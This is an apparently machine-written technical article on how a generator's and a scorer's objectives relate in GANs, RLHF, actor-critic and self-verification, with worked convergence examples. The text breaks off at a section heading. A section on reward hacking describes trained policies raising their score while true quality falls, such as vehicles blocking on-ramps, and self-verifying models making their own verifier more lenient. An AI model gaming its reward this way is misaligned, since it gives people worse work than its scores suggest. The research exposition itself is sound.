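# Shared and Opposed Objectives Between a Generator and Its Scorer in Machine Learning

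## Generators, scorers and how their objectives can relate

In machine learning, a generator is a model that produces outputs, such as images, sentences or the movements of a robot, and a scorer is a model that rates them. Engineers pair the two when they cannot write a formula for a good output but can train a second model to recognise one. The generator then learns from the scorer's ratings. The scorer's objective varies between designs. It may reward the scorer when the generator's outputs score well, when they score badly, or only when the ratings are accurate. In some designs, the scorer does not train at all.

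*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the best-known pairing for images, the generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns random noise into an image. Its scorer, the discriminator, receives real training images and generated ones, and outputs the probability that each is real. The discriminator trains as an ordinary classifier, with real images labeled 1 and generated images labeled 0, while the generator trains to make the discriminator misclassify. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

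To train a chatbot's reward model, people read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. From many such comparisons, the reward model learns to assign a number to any answer, and the chatbot is then trained to write answers with high numbers. A high score doesn't conflict with the reward model's objective as long as people would also have liked the answer, whereas a discriminator does worse at its objective whenever a generated image passes as real.

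### Four relations between the objectives

The notation comes from Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The generator has parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, and the scorer has parameters $\phi$. For an output $y$ the scorer returns a score $r_\phi(y)$. The generator maximises an objective $J$, which in the simplest case is its average score:

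$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(y)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution of outputs that the generator produces. If the scorer trains, it minimises a loss $L(\theta,\phi)$. True quality, meaning what the designers want from an output, is $U(y)$. In most applications nobody can compute $U$, which is why there is a scorer at all. The objectives can then stand in four relations:

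- Shared objective: $L=-J$. The same quantity rewards both models.
- Opposed objectives: $L=J$. Whatever one model gains, the other loses, which makes the pair a zero-sum game.
- Accuracy objective: $L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\tfrac12(r_\phi(y)-U(y))^2\right]$, or some other measure of prediction error. The scorer gains by predicting true quality, or the total reward that will follow an action, whether or not this helps the generator.
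- Fixed scorer: $\phi$ stays constant while $\theta$ changes, and there is no $L$ to minimise.

An accuracy objective for the scorer can act like an opposed objective on some outputs and like a shared one on others. If the generator is trained to raise its score, a more accurate scorer works against it by lowering scores that were too high and helps it by raising scores that were too low.

GANs look at first like an accuracy case, because the discriminator trains to classify correctly. But it predicts where an image came from, not how good it is, and the label on a generated image is 0 even if the image is flawless. In the original version both objectives come from one value function, with $D(x)$ as the discriminator's output and $G(z)$ as the image that the generator makes from noise $z$:

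$$V=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator maximises $V$ and the generator minimises it. So $L=-V$ and $J=-V$, hence $L=J$.

Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, explain the opposition by treating the GAN as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. They compare it with actor-critic methods, where an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the resulting reward. In their imaginary environment, the critic sees either the generator's picture or a real one, at random, and the reward is 1 for a real picture and 0 for a generated one. The generator cannot affect the reward, so whichever way it changes its pictures, the critic soon lowers its prediction for pictures of that kind. In ordinary actor-critic learning, better actions do lead to higher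 rewards, and Pfau and Vinyals describe the actor's and critic's losses as complementary.

Practitioners often train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, because the original form gives it almost no gradient when the discriminator scores its images near zero. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs points out that the game is then no longer zero-sum. The objectives are still opposed, because a change in $\phi$ that raises the score of a generated image raises both $J$ and the discriminator's loss on that image.

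The loss functions determine whether a generator and its scorer have shared or opposed objectives, and the labels papers use are a poor guide. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* says that GANs can also be thought of as cooperative, since the discriminator passes what it has learned on to the generator, but that this view had not changed the mathematics. *Cooperate or Compete* (Babu, Guravannavar and Hulgeri, 2022) uses "cooperation" for a training schedule in which the network whose performance has not worsened since the last batch skips its update, so that the weaker one can catch up. The two networks' losses stay opposed throughout.

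In game theory, a "cooperative game" usually means one with binding agreements, and the theory is about how groups should divide what they can earn together, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* A generator and a scorer with a shared objective have a common interest but have made no agreement, so calling their relationship a cooperative game can mislead readers.

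### Human feedback and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure behind the chatbot example; *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its standard form to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Developers first train a language model on example answers, which gives them a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores: equal scores mean even odds, and a wider gap means a more lopsided preference. Last, the chatbot, which in reinforcement learning goes by the name of policy, trains to maximise

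$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In the basic version $\phi$ stays fixed from here on.

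Many developers now use iterative RLHF, in which they collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. The reward model's loss then depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$, because they determine which answers the reward model learns from.

In every version the score is a stand-in for true quality, and the two can differ. Reward hacking means raising the score while true quality stays the same or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a score and a true reward hackable if there are two policies where one has a strictly higher score and the other has a strictly higher true reward. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and is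 worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2, so the score and the true reward are hackable. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms has a higher score but a lower true reward than another.

Their definition of hacking is stricter than the everyday one. Under the attic-and-bedroom score, a robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its score from 0 to 1, while the true value stays at 1. The pair still counts as unhackable because the true value did not fall.

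In another respect, the definition of hackability is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise freely, a score is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two is constant. Almost every practical score is therefore hackable. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects, knowing that a score is hackable does not establish whether the policy that training produces does good or harm.

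*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising the score leaves true reward lower than a base policy already achieved. In one of its examples, autonomous vehicles trained to raise average traffic speed end up blocking highway on-ramps. Cars on the highway move freely, but cars on the ramps stop, and true reward falls below that of typical human driving. This test is more useful for experiments because it applies to the policy that training actually found.

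### Signals, parameters and timing

Setups with the same relation between $J$ and $L$ can still differ in important ways, including whether the scorer receives an outside signal. This signal is information about true quality that comes from neither model, such as human labels, real data or a rule-based checker. Pfau and Vinyals observe that in both GANs and actor-critic methods, only the scorer has direct access to it. The generator learns about it only through the scorer, so it cannot independently correct the scorer's mistakes. Without an outside signal, only what the models learned earlier connects the score to true quality.

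A generator and its scorer may also share parameters. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that acts as its own verifier, a scorer that judges whether an answer meets stated requirements. In one example, a prompt fixes the number of bullet points, requires the answer to name Paris and bans the word "travel". The verifier judges each requirement separately, and an answer that meets two of the three earns 2/3. With a separate, fixed verifier, the generator can raise this reward only by writing answers that the verifier already rates highly. When the two share parameters ($\phi=\theta$), an update can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient. Dash and colleagues add labelled examples to the verifier's training as an outside signal.

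Methods also differ in when the generator and scorer train. Goodfellow and colleagues alternate $k$ discriminator steps with one generator step, and used $k=1$ in their experiments. In basic RLHF, the scorer finishes training before the policy starts. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides alignment methods by timing into those where both sides act within the same round and those with an explicit order of moves. This distinction comes from game theory, which also supplies terms for describing where training might settle.

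### Equilibria and leaders

We can treat the generator and the scorer as players, their parameters as strategies, and $J$ and $-L$ as their payoffs. A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff against the other's current strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

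A two-by-two game is enough to show how the relation between payoffs matters. The first table uses the numbers of a common-payoff game from Garrido-Merchán, with the players labeled as a generator and a scorer. Each cell lists the generator's payoff first.

| Shared objective | Scorer rewards short answers | Scorer rewards long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generator writes short answers | 8, 8 | −12, −12 |
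| Generator writes long answers | −12, −12 | 0, 0 |

If both models choose short answers, each receives 8 and neither can do better by changing alone. Both choosing long answers is also an equilibrium, even though each receives 0, because a model that switched alone would receive −12. The table does not include true quality, and if the designers want long answers, the outcome that is best for both models is the wrong one.

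The second table shows the game of matching pennies. The generator gains when the scorer accepts the style the generator used, and the scorer gains otherwise.

| Opposed objectives | Scorer accepts style A | Scorer accepts style B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator uses style A | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Generator uses style B | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the generator uses style A and the scorer accepts A, the scorer gains by switching to B. The generator then gains by switching to B, the scorer by going back to A, and the generator by following, which returns both to the start. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses between A and B at random with equal odds, and both get an average payoff of 0.

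The other two relations also have counterparts here. An accuracy objective makes the game general-sum, meaning that the payoffs have no fixed relation. A fixed scorer is no longer a player, so only the generator's choice remains. For example, if the scorer in the first table is fixed at "rewards short answers", the generator chooses between payoffs of 8 and −12, which is ordinary optimisation.

Nash equilibrium treats the players as moving at the same time. In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, one player commits first and the other observes the commitment and responds optimally. Garrido-Merchán gives an example where this changes the outcome. Each player has two actions, and the follower gets 1 if its action has the same number as the leader's and 0 otherwise. The leader gets 2 from its first action and 1 from its second if the follower plays its first action, and 4 and 3 if the follower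 plays its second. If both move at once, the leader plays its first action, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower matches it, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to a coin flip, both of the follower's actions have the same expected payoff. If the follower then breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing its second action, the leader averages 3.5.

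Committing to a strategy first does not always help. Von Neumann proved that in finite two-player zero-sum games with randomised strategies, the best payoff a player can guarantee equals its equilibrium payoff. *Games of GANs* (Mohebbi Moghadam, Boroomand and colleagues, 2021) singles this out as the most important theorem for GANs. In matching pennies, for example, a player loses nothing by announcing in advance that it will choose by flipping a fair coin. Two neural networks trained by gradient steps fall outside the theorem's conditions, so the order in which they move can matter even when their objectives are exactly opposed.

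Written as mathematics, a leader-follower game is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning one optimisation problem nested inside another. With the generator as leader it reads

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))\quad\text{where}\quad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$$

so the generator's objective counts only after the scorer has fully adapted to it.

Researchers disagree about who is the leader and who is the follower. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the critic the follower, which learns a best response to the actor, whereas Pfau and Vinyals put the critic's loss in the outer problem and the actor's in the inner one. For RLHF, Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. Garrido-Merchán treats the designer who chooses the reward model as the leader. Much of this disagreement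 can be resolved by specifying which model trains nearly to completion while the other is held fixed. A reward model that developers refit after every policy update is close to a follower, but if they freeze the reward model, the policy becomes the follower.

The table below compares six setups on the four questions. The last is the prover-verifier game, in which a prover writes answers with supporting arguments and a verifier learns which answers to accept by training on problems with known solutions. Some versions add a second prover that is rewarded when the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

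| Setup | Relation between objectives | Outside signal to the scorer | Order of updates | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | Opposed | Real data | Alternating or simultaneous, often one step each | No |
| Actor-critic | Accuracy | Reward from the environment | Both throughout training, sometimes with a faster critic | Not in the basic form; some designs share layers |
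| RLHF, fixed reward model | Fixed scorer, after earlier training for accuracy | Human comparisons, before policy training only | Scorer first, then the generator alone | No |
| RLHF, retrained reward model | Accuracy | Human comparisons on new outputs | Alternating rounds | No |
| Self-verification | Shared, unless developers add an accuracy term | None, unless developers add labelled examples | One update changes both | Yes |
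| Prover-verifier game | Accuracy for the verifier; opposed to any prover that argues for wrong answers | Known solutions | Usually alternating rounds | Usually not |

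## How training moves under each kind of objective

Suppose a generator outputs a single number $x$, which is also its only parameter and starts at 0. The ideal output is 10, and true quality is $U(x)=-\tfrac12(x-10)^2$. The scorer has one parameter, $\phi$. At each step, both parameters move at once, each by 0.1 times the slope of its own objective, in the direction that improves it. The numbers in this made-up example come from working through the updates by hand.

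### One example, four objectives

A fixed scorer with $r(x)=-\tfrac12(x-4)^2$ gives its highest score to 4. Each step moves $x$ a tenth of the remaining way to 4, so $x$ goes from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.76, and settles at 4. True quality rises from −50 to −18, but only because 4 lies between the start and the ideal. If the generator had started at 7, training against the same scorer would have lowered its quality from −4.5 to −18 while raising its score, which is reward hacking.

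For a shared objective, suppose both models maximise the score $-\tfrac12(x-\phi)^2$, with $\phi$ starting at 4. The generator moves $x$ towards $\phi$ and the scorer moves $\phi$ towards $x$. They meet at 2, where the score is 0, the highest possible. Neither update depends on the ideal of 10. Training can stop at any pair with $x=\phi$, and the starting values and step sizes determine which one it reaches. The models would meet at about 3.6 if the step size were 0.01 for the scorer and 0.1 for the generator, and at about 0.4 if the step sizes were swapped.

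Under an accuracy objective, the score is the same but the scorer minimises $\tfrac12(\phi-10)^2$, where the 10 comes from an outside signal such as human labels. Now $\phi$ moves to 10 and $x$ follows it. After 10 steps $\phi$ is 7.9 and $x$ is 4.2, and after 100 steps both are within 0.01 of the ideal. The result depends on the signal's accuracy, so if the labels wrongly put the ideal at 8, both would settle at 8.

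For opposed objectives, let the scorer give any number $x$ the score $\phi x$, and give it one real example, the number 10. The payoff is the real example's score minus the generated number's score:

$$V=\phi(10-x)$$

The scorer raises $V$ and the generator lowers it, so $L=J=-V$. With $\phi$ starting at 0, the updates are

$$x\leftarrow x+0.1\,\phi,\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi+0.1\,(10-x)$$

While $x$ is below 10, $\phi$ grows and pushes $x$ up. By step 16, $x$ has reached 10.3, but $\phi$ is then 10.8, so $x$ carries on to 21.7. By that point $\phi$ has turned negative, and $x$ falls back past 10 to −3.7. The pair circles the right answer, which is $x=10$ with $\phi=0$, and the circle widens. With $u=x-10$, the squared distance after one step is

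$$(u+0.1\phi)^2+(\phi-0.1u)^2=1.01\,(u^2+\phi^2)$$

so the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ at every step, from 10 to about 16.4 after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not reverse it. A thousand steps of size 0.01 take the distance to about 10.5.

| Objective | $x$ after 10 steps | After 30 | After 60 | After 100 | Where $x$ settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scorer | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
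| Shared | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 4.2 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Opposed | 4.3 | 21.5 | −2.9 | 24.1 | Nowhere |

### The Jacobian of the joint update

The same analysis works for models with millions of parameters, as long as training is close to a resting point. Put the two sets of parameters into one vector $w=(\theta,\phi)$ and collect the slopes in $v(w)=(-\nabla_\theta J,\ \nabla_\phi L)$. A simultaneous step of size $\eta$ is then $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,v(w)$, and a resting point is a place where $v=0$. The game's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of $v$:

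$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J & -\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J\\[2pt] \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L & \nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal blocks of $M$ describe how each model's gradient changes with its own parameters, and the off-diagonal blocks describe how it changes with the other model's parameters. Near a fixed point, each training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from that point by approximately $I-\eta M$.

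What happens next depends on the eigenvalues of $M$, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $M$ becomes $1-\eta\lambda$ in the update, and training converges if all of these have a magnitude below 1. A complex eigenvalue $\lambda=a+bi$ means that the parameters rotate as they move, and the condition becomes

$$\eta<\frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}$$

So if $a$ is positive, a small enough step size always works. If $a$ is zero and $b$ is not, no step size works.

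The three examples with a trained scorer have these Jacobians:

$$M_{\text{shared}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{accuracy}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M_{\text{opposed}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With a shared objective, $L=-J$, so $v$ is the gradient of $-J$ and $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $-J$. This matrix is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, so training cannot rotate around a resting point. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 corresponds to the gap between $x$ and $\phi$, which shrinks by a fifth at each step. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction in which $x$ and $\phi$ move together. The gradient has no component in that direction, so the starting point determines where they end up.

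With opposed objectives, $L=J$, and the two off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs. If the payoff is also bilinear, meaning linear in each model's parameters when the other's are fixed, the diagonal blocks are zero. The matrix is then antisymmetric, so swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign, and its nonzero eigenvalues are purely imaginary. In the example they are $\pm i$, and $1\pm0.1i$ has magnitude $\sqrt{1.01}$, the growth factor found above.

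The accuracy example has the eigenvalue 1 twice, and the 0 in its lower left corner means that the scorer's updates don't depend on the generator. In practice the scorer often learns from the generator's outputs, so that entry is rarely zero. Suppose the labellers' ideal shifts with what they see, by $s$ for each rise of 1 in $x$. The eigenvalues become $1\pm\sqrt{s}$. If $s$ is negative, the pair spirals into its resting point, provided the steps are small enough. If $s$ is above 1, one eigenvalue is negative and both models move away from the resting point. An accuracy objective therefore does not guarantee convergence.

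Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2019), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, use "cooperative" in another sense, based on the eigenvalues. They call a game purely cooperative if all its eigenvalues are real and positive, and purely adversarial if they are all imaginary. This definition classifies how parameters move near a resting point, not incentives, so the accuracy example is purely cooperative even though its scorer gains nothing from a high score. The shared example fails to qualify only because it has a zero eigenvalue.

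Most games lie between these extremes. Gidel and colleagues describe a family of opposed games with a dial $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\alpha\|\theta\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\theta^\top A\phi-\alpha\|\phi\|^2$$

This is a bilinear game at $\alpha=0$, and it splits into a separate problem for each model at $\alpha=1$. With one parameter each and $A=1$, the eigenvalues are $2\alpha\pm(1-\alpha)i$, so training can converge for any positive $\alpha$, though it may be slow. At $\alpha=0.1$, even the best step size reduces the distance to the solution by only about 2.4% per step.

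### Potential and Hamiltonian games

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, split every game's Jacobian $M$ uniquely into a symmetric part $S=\tfrac12(M+M^\top)$ and an antisymmetric part $A=\tfrac12(M-M^\top)$. If $A$ is zero everywhere, as it is whenever the players share an objective, the game is a potential game, and simultaneous training amounts to ordinary gradient descent on one function. If $S$ is zero everywhere, they call it a Hamiltonian game, after the equations that describe frictionless motion in physics.

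Hamiltonian games conserve the quantity $\mathcal H=\tfrac12\|v\|^2$ when the steps are infinitely small, much as a planet orbiting without friction conserves energy. In the opposed example, $\mathcal H$ is half the squared distance from the resting point, so the pair circles that point at a fixed distance. Finite steps follow a straight line where the true path curves, so each one lands slightly further out. Gradient descent on $\mathcal H$ would lead straight to the resting point.

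Potential and Hamiltonian games do not correspond exactly to shared and opposed objectives. Balduzzi and colleagues give a zero-sum game in which one player chooses $x$ to minimise $x^2+y^2$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise $-(x^2+y^2)$. Neither player's gradient depends on the other's choice, so training does not rotate, and the game has the potential $x^2-y^2$. Training still doesn't settle, because $y$ grows without limit. They also give a game that rotates although its losses, $x(y-b)$ and $-(x-a)y$, do not sum to zero. A bilinear game without added linear terms, however, is Hamiltonian exactly when it is zero-sum.

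Rotation is therefore possible when $L=J$, but we need the Jacobian to know whether it happens. If each model's objective curves enough in its own parameters, that curvature damps the rotation and the two models' parameters spiral inwards.

For games that mix the two parts, Balduzzi and colleagues propose symplectic gradient adjustment, which uses the antisymmetric part to correct each update. The correction requires two extra passes of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network. In a small GAN test designed to provoke mode collapse, where a generator produces only a few kinds of output, the adjusted updates converged quickly, while plain simultaneous updates failed completely. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) presents the theory at greater length.

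### The Dirac-GAN

A simple model closely related to the opposed example has shaped much of the theory of GAN training. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies this model, the Dirac-GAN, in which all the real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator gives any $x$ the score $\phi x$. The payoff is $f(\phi\theta)+f(0)$, where $f$ depends on the type of GAN. Setting $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$ gives the original GAN loss, and setting $f(t)=t$ gives the opposed example above, apart from a sign and a shift of 10.

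"Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?" proves that, for a generator with one parameter $\theta$ and a linear discriminator with slope $\phi$, $\theta^2+\phi^2$ stays constant when the steps are infinitely small. With simultaneous steps of any finite size $h$, the distance from equilibrium increases at every step, from any starting point except the equilibrium itself. Near the equilibrium, it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2f'(0)^2}$ per step. The paper attributes this to the discriminator's slope, which is steepest when the generator reaches the real data. Even a generator that starts exactly on the data drifts off it if $\phi$ isn't zero, because the discriminator receives no gradient there that would flatten its slope.

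Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved that GANs converge when training starts near the equilibrium, if the real and generated data spread smoothly over the whole space. The Dirac-GAN breaks that condition, and photographs probably do too, because most combinations of pixel values look like static and realistic images occupy a thin surface among them. On that surface, the discriminator can have a steep slope pointing away from the data without increasing its loss.

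Results on the Dirac-GAN don't always match practice. WGAN-GP, a popular GAN variant, does not converge on the Dirac-GAN, yet engineers have used it successfully on images. Mescheder and colleagues leave this discrepancy unexplained. Failure on the Dirac-GAN is therefore a warning about a method, but it doesn't prove that the method will produce bad images. Mescheder and colleagues also find that Goodfellow's original alternative generator loss, $\log D(G(z))$, does converge on the Dirac-GAN when steps are infinitely small, though extremely slowly.

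### Remedies for circling

The table shows how several remedies affect the opposed example. Distances are measured from the right answer, $x=10$ and $\phi=0$, and all start at 10. Step sizes are 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Distance after 100 steps | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 16.4 | Spirals outwards |
| Scorer's step size 1, generator's 0.01 | 86.0 | Spirals outwards |
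| Alternating steps | 10.2 | Circles |
| Extragradient | 6.1 | Spirals inwards |
| Paired forward and backward steps | 6.1 | Moves inwards |
| Penalty $\phi^2$ on the scorer | 0.004 | Settles without overshooting |

**Alternating steps.** If the generator moves first and the scorer responds to the new $x$, the quantity $u^2+\phi^2+0.1u\phi$ stays constant, so the distance keeps varying between about 9.8 and 10.3. Giving the scorer more steps per round doesn't help. Mescheder and colleagues prove that alternating updates on the Dirac-GAN do not pull the pair inwards at a steady rate, and that they diverge if the number of steps per round is too large for the step size. In the opposed example, they diverge beyond 400 scorer steps per generator step.

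**Extragradient** takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, then uses those slopes to step from the original point. On a circular path, the slopes a little further round point slightly inwards, so the actual step ends closer to the centre. Starting from $x=0$ and $\phi=0$, the trial step reaches $x=0$ and $\phi=1$, and the actual step reaches $x=0.1$ and $\phi=1$, which is 9.95 from the centre. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the centre by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, or 0.9901 when $\eta=0.1$.

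Extragradient also works with larger steps. At a step size of 0.5, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.0003, whereas plain simultaneous steps of that size would end about 700,000 away. Extragradient needs two gradient calculations per step, which takes a lot of compute for large networks. Optimistic gradient methods reduce this work by reusing an earlier gradient for the look-ahead.

**Negative momentum.** Momentum normally adds a fraction of the previous movement to the current one, which keeps training moving in a consistent direction. Gidel and colleagues subtract a fraction instead, which dampens oscillation. They prove that alternating steps converge in bilinear games if the model that moves first has a momentum of −½ and the other has none. In the opposed example, these settings shrink the orbit by about 0.1% per step in the long run, compared with 0.5% for extragradient. When they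 trained image GANs with alternating steps, negative momentum on the discriminator generally gave better samples.

**A penalty on $\phi$.** Suppose the scorer now maximises $V-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\phi^2$, so that it pays for a steep slope. The eigenvalues become

$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-1}$$

Any positive $\gamma$ gives both eigenvalues a positive real part. At $\gamma=2$, the setting in the table, both eigenvalues are 1 and there is no rotation. When $\gamma$ is at most 2, the step size must still be smaller than $\gamma$. With a step size of 0.1 and $\gamma=0.1$, the penalty exactly cancels the outward drift, and the pair keeps circling.

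The penalty is zero at $\phi=0$, where $\phi$ should end up, so it does not move the resting point. For neural networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the squared slope of the discriminator's output with respect to the image, measured on real images. With this penalty, they trained generators stably on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Without it, training on the same data quickly ended in mode collapse.

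Another remedy is to add random noise to the real and generated data, which makes training with the original GAN loss converge on the Dirac-GAN. This would have no effect in the opposed example, because the payoff there is linear and the noise averages out.

**Unequal learning rates.** Engineers often give the scorer a higher learning rate so that it can keep up with the generator. This doesn't help in bilinear games without a penalty, where Gidel and colleagues show that the growth rate depends only on the product of the two step sizes. In the opposed example, step sizes of 1 and 0.01 produce exactly the same sequence of $x$ as 0.1 and 0.1, which have the same product, but $\phi$ is ten times as large.

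*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* (Heusel et al., 2017) proves convergence to a point where neither player can gain from a small change, provided that the discriminator's training settles at a stable point for every fixed generator. The opposed example doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If $x$ stays at 9, then $V=\phi$, and the scorer can raise $\phi$ forever. Heusel and colleagues note that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, can supply the needed stability. With the penalty above, the scorer's best response is $\phi=(10-x)/\gamma$, and a slow generator that follows it goes straight to 10. In their experiments on images and text, separate learning rates improved GAN training, so real networks can benefit even if the bilinear game doesn't.

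**Backward steps.** Shugart and Altschuler (2025) prove in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that plain gradient steps fail to converge on every nontrivial bilinear game if the step sizes are constant, never negative, or equal for both players. Their schedule avoids all three. For bilinear games, one player moves forwards while the other moves backwards, and then they swap. In the opposed example, the first step takes $\phi$ from 0 to −1 and leaves $x$ at 0, and the second takes $\phi$ back to 0 and $x$ to 0.1. Each pair of steps multiplies the distance by 0.99. Extragradient needs twice as many gradient calculations to make about the same progress.

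The paper compares the method to parallel parking, in which a car moves forwards and backwards to end up further to the side. The simple swap fails in games whose slopes are not linear, so the paper uses a modified, randomised schedule for those. Its results are about whether and how fast the method converges in theory, and it includes no tests on GAN training.

### What the convergence theorems assume

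Many of the guarantees for neural networks are local, meaning that they apply only if training starts close enough to a resting point. Mescheder and colleagues' local proof for their gradient penalty assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the real data exactly, that the discriminator can be flat around those data and can detect any small departure from the real distribution, and that $f$ has a suitable curvature. *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty mu-Wasserstein GAN* (2018) notes that training the Dirac-GAN with the same penalty converges from any start, but this result does not extend to GANs in general.

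The theorem by Heusel and colleagues is more realistic in one respect, because it allows for noisy gradients from small batches of data. But it requires the learning rates to shrink over time, with the generator's becoming negligible relative to the discriminator's. It also requires the parameters to stay bounded and the gradients to change smoothly, which excludes networks that use the common ReLU unit. The discriminator only needs to converge to a stable point when it starts nearby, so the equilibrium is again local.

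Global guarantees exist for games with a simpler shape. Franci and Grammatico (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks via stochastic Nash games*, prove convergence for a method that needs one gradient calculation per step instead of extragradient's two. They assume that each player's cost is convex, or bowl-shaped, in its own parameters, that the parameters stay within bounded sets, and that the game is monotone. Monotone means that for any two points $w$ and $w'$,

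$$\langle v(w)-v(w'),\,w-w'\rangle\ge0$$

so that infinitely small training steps never drive two runs further apart. In the opposed example this product is exactly 0. It meets the condition with nothing to spare, and plain gradient steps need something stronger. Even under these assumptions, the method reaches an exact solution only if the batches of data keep growing. With fixed batches, an averaged version gets near one.

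Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. In *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), Franci and Grammatico acknowledge that GANs are seldom monotone. Shugart and Altschuler likewise assume a payoff that is convex for one player and concave for the other. In the general case, their guarantee applies to the best point visited, not the last.

Some older theorems avoid the problem by averaging all the points that training has visited. This works for a bounded orbit, since the average of the points on a circle is its centre, but not for a spiral that grows geometrically. Averaging the parameters of many different networks also often gives a network that produces nonsense.

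### Settling and settling well

The four examples show that, for any generator and scorer, we need to ask both whether training settles and whether the resting point is good. With either the fixed scorer or the shared objective, training settles at the wrong number. With opposed objectives, the resting point is exactly right, but plain training never reaches it. Training settles at a good point only with the accuracy objective, which depends on correct labels.

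We can use the Jacobian to answer only the first question. If the ideal in the accuracy example changed from 10 to 7 while the labels still gave 10, every eigenvalue would stay the same and training would converge just as fast, but to the wrong place. Remedies for circling also don't guarantee that training converges to the right place. If the penalty in the opposed example pulled $\phi$ towards 1 instead of 0, with $\gamma=2$, training would still settle, but at $x=12$.

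Gidel and colleagues point out that gradient training can be stable at points that are not equilibria, where one of the players could still gain by making a small change on its own. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that no single number measures the progress of two models with different objectives, because the models have no common loss.

The score is a particularly poor measure of progress. In the shared example, it rises at every step until it reaches its maximum, with $x$ at 2. In the accuracy example, it falls from −8 to about −9.6 over the first few steps because $\phi$ moves away faster than $x$ follows, even though each step brings $x$ closer to 10.

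## Opposed objectives: discriminators and learned rewards for imitation

Neither loss in a GAN measures the generator's progress, but we can work out what the generator would minimise if we fully trained the discriminator before every generator step.

### The optimal discriminator

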